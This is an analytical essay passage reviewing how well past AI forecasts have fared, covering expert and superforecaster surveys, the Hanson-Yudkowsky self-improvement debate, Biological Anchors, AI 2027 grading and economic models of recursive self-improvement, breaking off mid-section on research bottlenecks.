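The institute also compared forecasters' short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-run risks, such as human extinction by 2100, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. Accuracy on three-year questions may be a poor guide to whose views on 2100 to trust, or 38 questions may be too few to detect a link.

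### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast AI's progress over the coming year in a survey run by the website AI Digest. Epoch AI published an analysis of the results, written with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The starting scores below include o3, a model OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
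|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 matches a human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
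| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were mostly close, but the revenue forecast was only about half the actual figure. Part of the error came from the survey's starting value, an OpenAI figure from August 2024. The correct starting value, the total at the end of 2024, was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting value would have given only $19.2 billion.

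The forecasters also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time, but three related events are too few to judge anyone's skill.

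These forecasters were far from typical. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, yet they underestimated AI revenue. Those who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. People can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about how well those scores indicate AI's ability to replace workers.

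### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started asking a fixed panel for new forecasts about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts, who include computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions, and all of them explain their forecasts in writing.

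Experts from different professions gave similar forecasts. Of 408 comparisons between groups of experts, 7.8% showed a statistically significant difference, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance. Economists on the panel were not noticeably more sceptical than computer scientists, although Coey describes a dispute between the two professions about bottlenecks.

Most of the panel's questions are about 2027 or later, but AI has already passed some of the levels the panel forecast. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts by the panel, researchers and company leaders with events up to October 2026. The table also uses two of the panel's reports from the Forecasting Research Institute, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

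| Quantity | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Experts: 75% by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test | Experts: 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33% by around the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
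| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| US work done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The programming test had only 15 problems at the time, so the result is less dramatic than it looks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader of the institute's report pointed out that the best earlier models had each solved only one, but three between them.

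The third row uses the time horizon of AI models. This is the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The panel made these forecasts between 20 April and 11 May 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours. In 2025 one panellist had estimated that time horizons were growing 4- to 10-fold a year, a rate that would give 4 to 7.5 hours by the end of 2026. Todd predicted 6 hours, while the median expert expected slower growth. On 8 May, during the survey, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

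All the errors in the table are underestimates, partly because of when Todd and the institute checked. A forecast that AI will reach 75% by 2030 can prove too low in 2026, but it can't prove too high until 2030. The panel's forecasts for driverless taxis, new drugs and electricity use could still prove too high. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on economic output and employment by now.

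According to Todd, the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Events they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months. That is a much better record than car and technology executives had with driverless vehicles, but it applies mainly to predictions about what AI can do. In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said unemployment could reach 10 to 20% within one to five years, and there is little sign of such a rise so far.

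Todd had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but still underestimated progress. One reason was that Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old rate of improvement and the faster rate that began in 2024, and the faster rate continued. Todd had also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. If a score doubles at regular intervals, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so small early gains can signal large later ones.

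### When do experts expect human-level AI?

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI in the panel's eighth wave, in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

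The panel's ratings of AI's likely impact by 2040 rose after its first wave in 2025. Both waves used a scale where 7 means a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

Older surveys of AI researchers show a larger shift. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date for human-level AI moved from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in a 2023 survey. It leaves open whether researchers were responding to real progress or following an old habit of predicting AGI in 15 to 25 years. The 2023 median was 24 years away, and the panel's forecast of 2050 is also 24 years away, although the two groups answered different questions.

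The wording of a question can change forecasts more than several years of progress do. The 2023 survey asked some researchers when machines could outperform people at every task, and others when every occupation could be fully automated. The median answer was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job.

In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed researchers' forecasts for 32 narrower milestones from the first of these surveys, held about six years earlier, and judged them about right overall. Researchers' forecasts about mathematics have since been much less accurate.

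### The Millennium Prize problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution to each of seven unsolved problems. Mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. Todd reports a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers forecast when AI would solve an unsolved problem of this kind. Their median forecast was about 2054. In September 2026 an OpenAI system seems to have solved one of the seven, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for how fluids flow. Todd notes that formally validating the result could take several years.

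The panel had answered a similar question in August and September 2025. In that survey, reported in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve such a problem or substantially help to solve it by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040.

Many of the people who gave low probabilities noted that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. Others thought existing kinds of AI could apply known techniques but not produce the "deep conceptual breakthroughs" required. People who gave high probabilities often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year and a half. The apparent solution came from a rival company a couple of months after that.

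But the sceptics will probably get better scores for 2027. The panel's question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay institute accepts the solution, and the institute's rules require a wait of at least two years after publication. A solution from September 2026 therefore can't count by the end of 2027. Someone who gave 3% because they thought AI lacked creativity seems to have been wrong about AI, but will earn an almost perfect Brier score of 0.0009. Todd calls a personal forecast of 7% by December 2027 "woefully off", but it would also score well under the panel's rule.

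In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, who also worked on the panel study, gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. His 2027 forecast was low because the rules require a two-year wait. A sceptic who also gave 2% would get the same score, although Mayland thought AI might soon solve a Millennium Prize problem. The deadline at the end of 2030 will be a fairer test of beliefs about AI, but still an imperfect one, because the Clay institute took more than seven years after publication to award its first prize.

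### Did forecasters who listed obstacles do worse?

Murphy and colleagues found that panellists who forecast high FrontierMath scores often pointed to the recent trend, while those who forecast low scores often said that progress was slowing or that AI systems had fundamental limits. The score then rose far above the median forecast.

However, the reasons don't divide neatly into trends and obstacles. Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-curve, and one optimist thought FrontierMath scores were approaching its steep middle, while one pessimist thought they were nearing its flat top. Optimists also gave causes, such as heavy investment in mathematical AI and the benefits of letting a model compute for longer on each problem. The pessimists looked right for a few months, because the top score reached 29% in August 2025 and had not risen when the panel's first results appeared in November.

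Epoch AI also looked at the reasons that a few dozen people gave in the AI Digest survey, and found that arguments about causes could push forecasts too low or too high:

- For Cybench, some people stressed how hard the tasks were without extending the trend in scores. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that made their models look dangerous. The median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.
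- For SWE-bench Verified, people gave reasons to expect rapid progress, such as companies training their models specifically to do well on it. The median forecast was 7 points too high.
- For RE-Bench, people who forecast between 0.9 and 1.2 tended to rely more on past rates of improvement, and the result was 1.13. Those with higher forecasts tended to list reasons for fast progress. Some forecasts even exceeded the highest score that seemed theoretically possible, about 1.8.
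- For revenue, people who extended past growth were too low, because growth sped up.

The first three cases favour trend extrapolation over reasoning about causes, and the fourth shows how extrapolation fails. But the evidence is weak because few people explained their forecasts, and those who did may differ from those who didn't. Epoch AI also read the explanations after the results were known, when it is easier to find a reason for each error.

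Nobody seems to have directly compared the accuracy of obstacle lists with that of trend lines or single mechanisms in these tournaments. Murphy and colleagues grouped the panel's explanations by whether the forecast was high or low. This shows how optimists and pessimists argued, but not how accurate each style of reasoning was, because a pessimist might rely on one obstacle, such as a shortage of electricity, and an optimist might combine many causes.

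Mayland's forecast for driverless taxis shows how hard it can be to tell what a forecast depends on. He considered regulation, manufacturing, investment, possible accidents and the rules for classifying self-driving cars, and thought he gave more weight to practical barriers than the average expert did. He predicted that driverless vehicles would provide 2.2% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. The share was 0.27% at the end of 2024, and doubling it every year gives those figures. His numbers therefore came from extending the trend, though the other factors may have convinced him to trust it.

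Extrapolating a trend can give a more accurate forecast than reasoning from a list of obstacles, but this accuracy is not evidence for any particular mechanism. The trend in FrontierMath scores reflects more computing power, better training methods, more spending and whatever obstacles slowed these down. Accurate forecasts based on the trend show that the combined effect of these factors continued, but not that one of them outweighed the rest. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the people who forecast AI best largely did so by taking straight lines on logarithmic graphs seriously, even when the implications sounded like science fiction. By Nardo's account, the same people have done worse on politics, the economy and culture, where such lines are harder to find.

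Knowledge of causes could still help a forecaster choose which trend to extend. In early 2025 Todd had to decide whether AI's faster progress since 2024 would last. A forecaster with good reason to think the new training methods would keep working could have confidently chosen the faster rate, while one who correctly foresaw a chip shortage could have chosen the slower one. Either forecast would look like trend extrapolation, but its accuracy would depend on reasoning about causes.

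The panel has collected most of what a proper test would need, including dated forecasts and 1.7 million words of explanation from its first three waves alone. Researchers could label each explanation as relying mainly on a trend, one mechanism or several factors, then compare the forecasts' scores. In later waves, they could also randomly assign panellists to extend a trend, argue from one driver or list obstacles.

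## How have arguments about rapid AI self-improvement fared?

People who expect rapid AI self-improvement claim that AI's abilities will rise quickly and that AI will then sharply speed up its own development. The first claim has mostly held up, although some forecasters expected faster progress and others slower. Evidence on the second is only starting to appear, because until recently AI did little AI research.

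### The Hanson-Yudkowsky debate

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about the second claim in a long series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts, a transcript of their 2011 in-person debate, and a later technical report by Yudkowsky. "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for an AI going from unremarkable to far more intelligent than anything else on Earth within weeks or hours.

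Yudkowsky thought that only about ten deep insights, and perhaps just one or two important ones, separated the AI of the time from human-level intelligence. He argued that an AI that understood its own design could improve it, and that the improved version would be better at finding the next improvement. He expected the gains to stay with the AI that made them, because every project used a different design and couldn't easily adopt another's changes. He didn't expect hardware to limit the process much, and guessed that a 2008 desktop computer, or even one from 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a person's. Human brains are four times the size of chimpanzees', but he attributed most of the difference in ability to better algorithms.

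Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, whose tools help improve one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. The closest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that most tools need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users, as well as a few big ones.

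He also listed factors that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead. A lead grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and shrinks when rivals can copy each other or share standards. Yudkowsky accepted the list but added how quickly a competitor's output feeds into its next round of improvement. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not.

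Hanson did not deny that AI could improve itself, and both he and Yudkowsky expected machine intelligence to make the economy grow very fast. Hanson thought the combined effect of many innovations would improve the whole economy together, while Yudkowsky thought a single feedback loop could let one project outgrow everyone else.

### Who predicted better?

In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), 1a3orn, a writer on the forum LessWrong, searched the roughly 700 pages of the debate for predictions that later events had tested. For each one, 1a3orn asked whether a believer in Hanson or in Yudkowsky would have been more surprised by what happened.

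| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Better prediction, according to 1a3orn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Would AI or emulated human brains come first? | AI | Emulations, by a small margin | Yudkowsky |
| Could AI systems easily share what they had learned? | No | Yes, as designs converged | Hanson |
| Would one project's improvements help other projects? | Rarely | Yes | Hanson |
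| Would progress depend mainly on algorithms or on computing power? | Algorithms | Much more on computing power | Hanson |
| Would AI need the knowledge people have built up? | Not much | Yes | Unclear, perhaps Hanson |
| Would progress come from a few big insights or many small ones? | A few | Many | Unclear, perhaps Hanson |

1a3orn concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better, but that a reasonable person could call it a tie or a clear win for Hanson.

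Yudkowsky's best prediction was his doubt about Cyc, a project whose engineers typed in facts such as "Bob works as an engineer" so that software could reason from them. Today's leading AI systems don't use Cyc. He was also right that AI would arrive before brain emulations, which are detailed scans of human brains run as software. 1a3orn gave this second prediction less weight because Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson had both been very unsure about dates.

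Hanson's best predictions came from the history of technology. New products usually start in many forms and then converge on one, so he expected AI designs to converge too, which would make sharing easier. Nearly all leading AI systems are now neural networks, and most use a design called the transformer. An improvement to the transformer can help with language, speech and images. Hanson gets credit for two kinds of sharing in the table, but they follow from the same convergence, so they are closer to one success than two.

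The prediction about computing power is probably the most important. Hanson said in 2011 that AI advances when hardware gets cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously", which describes the period from 2012 to 2020 well. Modern deep learning took off in 2012, when researchers used graphics chips to train a much larger image-recognition network than before. For the next eight years, the computing power used to train leading models doubled about every six months.

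The disagreement over how much AI would need human-made content was harder to score. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned, without studying human games, to play Go better than any person, and Yudkowsky cited it as evidence for his side. But DeepMind's program for the more complicated game StarCraft II needed to learn from human games first, and language models learn from a large share of everything people have written.

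Yudkowsky has also claimed credit for predicting that simple designs would work across many subjects. He says GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was simpler and more general than even he had argued. 1a3orn searched the debate and could not find a clear version of this prediction. Yudkowsky had said a human-level AI would be able to learn many jobs, but that is a prediction about the AI's range, not the simplicity of its design.

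### Objections to the scoring

Readers of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* disputed several of the points awarded to Hanson. 1a3orn had noted that people can merge two neural networks by averaging their internal numbers. One reader replied that this works only when the networks share their early training, which most pairs of language models don't. Another pointed out that companies mostly retrain their systems from scratch, as Yudkowsky's view would predict. Others answered that developers often train small models on text written by larger ones, which is a form of sharing.

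Another objection was that Hanson would not have expected deep learning to work at all. He admired Cyc because he thought intelligence required a huge amount of separately built knowledge, but GPT-3 is a single large network trained on text. Hanson was right to emphasise computing power, but he seems to have been wrong about how people would use it.

Newer data make the dispute about algorithms look more even. Estimates by Epoch AI, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), imply that the computing power used in the largest training runs grows 3.6-fold each year, while better algorithms make that computing power three times as effective each year. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms therefore account for about 46% of the growth in effective computing power. Yudkowsky was wrong that hardware would hardly matter, but Hanson was also wrong to give new designs "only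 small credit".

Events since 2023 support Hanson's view that no single project would pull away from the rest. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the top American AI companies zero to two months apart. The evidence on human-made content has moved a little towards Yudkowsky, because companies now also train models on the models' own attempts at problems, but those models still start by learning from human text.

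None of the seven questions tests whether an AI can transform itself within weeks. Yudkowsky gave no date for this, so it doesn't count as a miss that it hasn't happened yet, but one can still ask whether his way of reasoning deserves trust. In a later published conversation, Richard Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed Ngo's complaint that Yudkowsky's early writing about self-improvement focused too much on one powerful idea. The scoring partly supports this complaint. According to 1a3orn, Yudkowsky's predictions about computing power came from his own theory of how human brains evolved and mostly failed, while Hanson's predictions from established economic ideas mostly succeeded. But seven questions, some of them closely related, are too few to show that one method is better.

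### Why did biological anchors give such a late date?

*Biological Anchors*, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, forecast when "transformative" AI would arrive. According to a post on Astral Codex Ten, its main results were a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train such an AI, using several comparisons with biology. One was based on the human brain, and another on all the computation that animal brains performed during evolution. She then estimated how quickly effective computing power was growing. This is the computing power developers can afford, multiplied by how efficiently their algorithms use it. The forecast date is when effective computing power reaches the amount needed for training.

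Critics of Cotra's model concentrated on its biological comparisons, but these mattered little. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, found that the highest and lowest comparisons roughly cancel out, and that using only the most plausible one hardly changes the result. Growth in effective computing power mattered far more. The model and Tom Davidson's 2023 update of it both implied growth of 3.6-fold a year, but the actual rate was 10.7-fold.

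Most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%. The table shows the effect in a simplified version of the model, in which the requirement is a trillion times what was available in 2020 and the growth rate is constant.

| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective computing power | Years to grow a trillionfold |
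|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| Original estimates, except that algorithms improve by 200% a year | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| Epoch AI's estimates for everything | 10.7-fold | 12 |

Correcting Cotra's estimate of how fast algorithms improve removes nine of the ten years of error. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on this estimate than on any other main part of the model. She based it mainly on a paper on image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She lowered that rate because researchers can improve faster on a narrow, well-defined task than on general intelligence. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on difficult tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 program had become an easy task.

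A blogger called Nostalgebraist noticed the weakness at the time. He argued that the model, though complicated, depended on one or two numbers, and he mentioned the thin evidence for algorithmic progress almost as an aside. Marius Hobbhahn said the model was overconfident because it used single values for such quantities instead of ranges. Yudkowsky expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. No such approach has appeared, but he was right to expect faster progress than Cotra did.

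One reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure had shaped Cotra's forecast, since a much earlier date would have seemed absurd in 2020. Alexander replied that Cotra had used the only suitable study available, and that adjusting its figure upwards instead of downwards would still have given too late a date. The reader answered that Cotra had moved her forecast earlier in 2022 by changing about five other parts of the model, and could have done the same in 2020. Neither argument shows why Cotra made her original choices.

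AGI has not arrived, so nobody yet knows whether the 2052 forecast is wrong. Alexander considers a date in the 2050s implausible, but the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel still expected AGI in 2050. The growth rates are firmer evidence, because researchers have measured them.

*Biological Anchors* has many parts, like a multi-factor forecast, but its conclusion depends on one driver, effective computing power. That driver was a good choice, but the model failed because Cotra underestimated how fast effective computing power would grow. Davidson later added AI self-improvement to the model, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. John Crox then put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's version, which moved the date another 13 years, to 2030. The model's date therefore depends slightly more on ordinary growth than on AI speeding up its own development.

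Cotra's newer forecasts have also been slightly too cautious, by her own account. In January 2026 she listed five tasks she gave AI about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and five harder ones she put at about 20%. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she checked them in mid-August with help from two AI models. Of the 80% tasks, AI had beaten a Pokémon game, solved the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and probably made a simple story game. Of the harder tasks, she judged that AI had met at least the spirit of the one about producing publishable mathematics, but was far from being able to organise a wedding.

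Cotra estimated that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. But her probabilities implied that AI would complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December. By August it had completed about three easier tasks and one harder one, which is modest evidence that she was too cautious. She also did not automatically raise her estimate of the likelihood of an imminent intelligence explosion, partly because she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

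### "What 2026 Looks Like"

In 2021, a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published a blog post that described how AI might develop in each year from 2022 to 2026. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) checked 35 of the post's predictions for 2022 to 2024.

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
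| **Total** | **19** | **9** | **7** |

Kokotajlo predicted that the largest training run by 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. A reader pointed out that xAI's Grok-2, trained that year, used about 3 × 10²⁵. His predictions about markets and public opinion were less accurate. He expected excitement about AI to fade in 2024 as growth in chatbot use slowed, and he expected new factories to ease the chip shortage. The evaluator thought that his technical predictions were generally more accurate than his social ones, and that he had underestimated AI's capabilities. Other futurists have also predicted technology more accurately than its effects.

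The evaluator spent only about an hour on the scoring, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after Eli Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo, commented on them. Alexander has also praised the post, writing in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that it reads like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following years. But Alexander had helped write Kokotajlo's next scenario, which that article introduced.

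The post contains little about self-improvement. Kokotajlo had meant to continue the story to AGI and beyond, but he "chickened out", as he put it when introducing *AI 2027*, and stopped at 2026.

### Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He extrapolated trends in computing power and algorithms, expecting each to contribute about a threefold gain every year. Together these give about tenfold growth a year, close to the 10.7-fold that Epoch AI's estimates imply. From this he concluded that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible, and that automated researchers could then compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less.

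*How did Leo do* (2026) reports an evaluation from March 2026, done mostly by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and checked for errors by Google's Gemini. The clearest miss it found was revenue. Aschenbrenner had predicted AI revenue of $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and the best figure Claude could find was $60 billion. But Todd found that OpenAI and Anthropic together reached an annual rate of $100 billion by July. The prediction was therefore almost exactly right for the industry, but wrong if he meant a single company.

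A reader who keeps a separate scorecard counted three of the essay's predictions as on track: AI's growing abilities, the pace of scaling and the surge in investment. The reader marked as wrong the prediction that freely available models would fall far behind. Chinese companies have kept such models within about three to six months of the best private ones. Other readers disagreed about whether the United States and China were in the race Aschenbrenner had predicted. Chinese companies had become more competitive, but there was little sign that the Chinese government was making AGI a priority.

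All the successful predictions concern the first claim, that AI's abilities would rise quickly. The deadline for AGI is still a year away, and the predicted explosion in research would come after it.

### How fast has AI 2027 come true?

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding early in 2027, then speeds up its own development and reaches superintelligence by the end of the year. It draws on trend lines, war games and expert feedback. One of its authors, commenting on *My AI Predictions for 2027*, called the scenario roughly their "80th percentile" for speed, meaning that they thought slower progress was about 80% likely.

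In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, graded its predictions for 2025 and found that progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. They gave each quantity a pace, where 1 means on schedule, and averaged the results. A quantity that took a year to double instead of the predicted six months would have a pace of 0.5.

| Prediction for 2025 | In the scenario | What happened |
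|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading AI company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top company over its US rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The average depends on how the predictions are grouped. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average within each category first, so that computing power didn't dominate, which gave 58 to 66%. Although they were grading their own work, they used the lower figure as their headline.

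One important measure, the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, was growing 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the forecast's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the graph originally published with the forecast, which contained an error.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) graded the scenario again and put progress at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace, with about 75% as the main figure. Some of the increase may come from changes in method. The update dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the large miss on SWE-bench. It also dropped the old predictions about computing power, which had been mostly on schedule, so the overall effect of the changes is hard to judge.

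The scenario's largest error was about public attention to AI, which barely rose in the survey its authors had chosen. Some readers thought public attention shouldn't count towards the pace of progress, because it doesn't make AI improve faster. Leaving it out would raise the measured pace. The scenario also had the Chinese government combining the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but its authors found no sign that this had happened.

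At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The scenario has the takeoff starting about 21 months after publication and ending about 33 months after, and dividing by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months. This calculation assumes that a takeoff will happen and that the pace of ordinary progress in 2025 shows how long it will last. The grades support the first part of the scenario much better than the second.

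The AI 2027 forecasts also allow a small comparison between a model and a forecaster who adjusts it for unknown obstacles. The original timelines model predicted a "superhuman coder" by December 2028. Lifland moved his own median to 2030 to allow for mistakes and delays the model might have missed. According to the AI Futures Project, he now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. The milestone hasn't arrived, so this is only provisional evidence in favour of such adjustments.

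### Has AI started to speed up its own development?

*AI 2027* scored only 17% on the measure closest to self-improvement, how much AI speeds up software research at AI companies. One of its authors explained on the blog Second Thoughts that the score was low mostly because the starting estimate had changed. After *AI 2027* came out, a METR study found that AI tools had slowed some programmers down, and the authors then decided that they had overestimated AI's effect in early 2025. In a discussion of the grading, the AI Futures Project put the speedup in late 2025 at about the level it had originally assumed for the start of that year.

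The current speedup from AI is also uncertain. In August 2026 Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at AI companies about twice as fast. He treated 1.04 times, from a METR study, as roughly the lowest plausible figure. Anthropic employees surveyed in April gave an average of 4 times, which the authors suspect is an overestimate.

Their new forecast extrapolates this speedup. They subtract 1 from it, so that zero means no help from AI, and assume the remainder doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo uses a doubling time of five months and thinks AI will have automated coding when the speedup reaches 20 times. Starting from a speedup of 2 times, the remainder must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. Starting from 4 times gives September 2027, and starting from 1.04 times gives April 2030.

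Kokotajlo found it reassuring that two other methods, based on company revenue and on the length of tasks AI can do, gave similar dates. But the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they admit they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their views. The three results therefore share some errors.

The forecast dates have also changed quickly. They got later during 2025, but in the first months of 2026 Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Even an accurate date for automated coding would not show how fast AI would improve afterwards, because AI companies also need chips, data and time to run experiments.

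## What does the record imply for the speed of an AI takeoff?

Automating AI research would make it faster, but the speedup could then grow, level off or fade. The outcome depends largely on two quantities that nobody has measured well: how much progress extra research effort brings, and how well research labour can replace the computing power that experiments need.

### The feedback argument

Suppose a company has a fixed stock of chips and AI that can do all of its researchers' work. If the AI makes its own software twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The larger workforce can search faster for the next improvement, but that improvement is probably harder to find.

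In their 2025 work on a "software intelligence explosion", Eth and Davidson compare these two effects using r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. With a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^((1 − r)/r) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. The table applies this formula to ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain, when the first doubling takes a year.

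| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 25 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 3.3 years |

A feedback loop can therefore sustain itself and still be gradual. The starting speed matters too. If the first doubling took three months and r were 1.2, the thousandfold gain would take about 19 months, which is fast but much slower than the weeks or hours Yudkowsky had in mind in 2008.

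*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two feedback loops. In one, better algorithms directly make further improvements easier or harder to find. In the other, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds more improvements. The strength of each link in a loop is its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities along a loop gives the loop's strength, and progress accelerates by itself if the two loops' strengths add up to more than 1.

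Suppose a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency directly raises the amount of new efficiency found each year by 0.4%. It also makes AI 0.5% more capable, and each 1% gain in capability raises that yearly amount by another 1%. The total increase is 0.4% + 0.5 × 1%, or 0.9%. This is less than the 1% gain that produced it, so the growth rate falls unless people add researchers or chips. If AI became more useful for research, so that each 1% gain in capability raised the yearly amount by 1.4%, the total would be 1.1% and the growth rate would rise. These numbers are invented, but they show how a modest change in one effect can reverse the result.

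The direct loop has been too weak to drive a takeoff on its own. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, its elasticity is well below 1, so companies have needed more and more research effort to maintain a steady rate of improvement. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies, including Eth and Davidson's, that found the same for software and AI algorithms. A self-sustaining takeoff therefore requires AI to contribute enough to research to make up the shortfall.

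Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would accelerate in a self-sustaining way if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores, made AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them imply a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Productivity would double after eight points at 9%, compared with five points at 15%. The calculation is rough, and Cunningham and colleagues say the gain per point has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

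### The bottleneck argument

AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Economists often combine two inputs with this formula:

output = [0.5·K^ρ + 0.5·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

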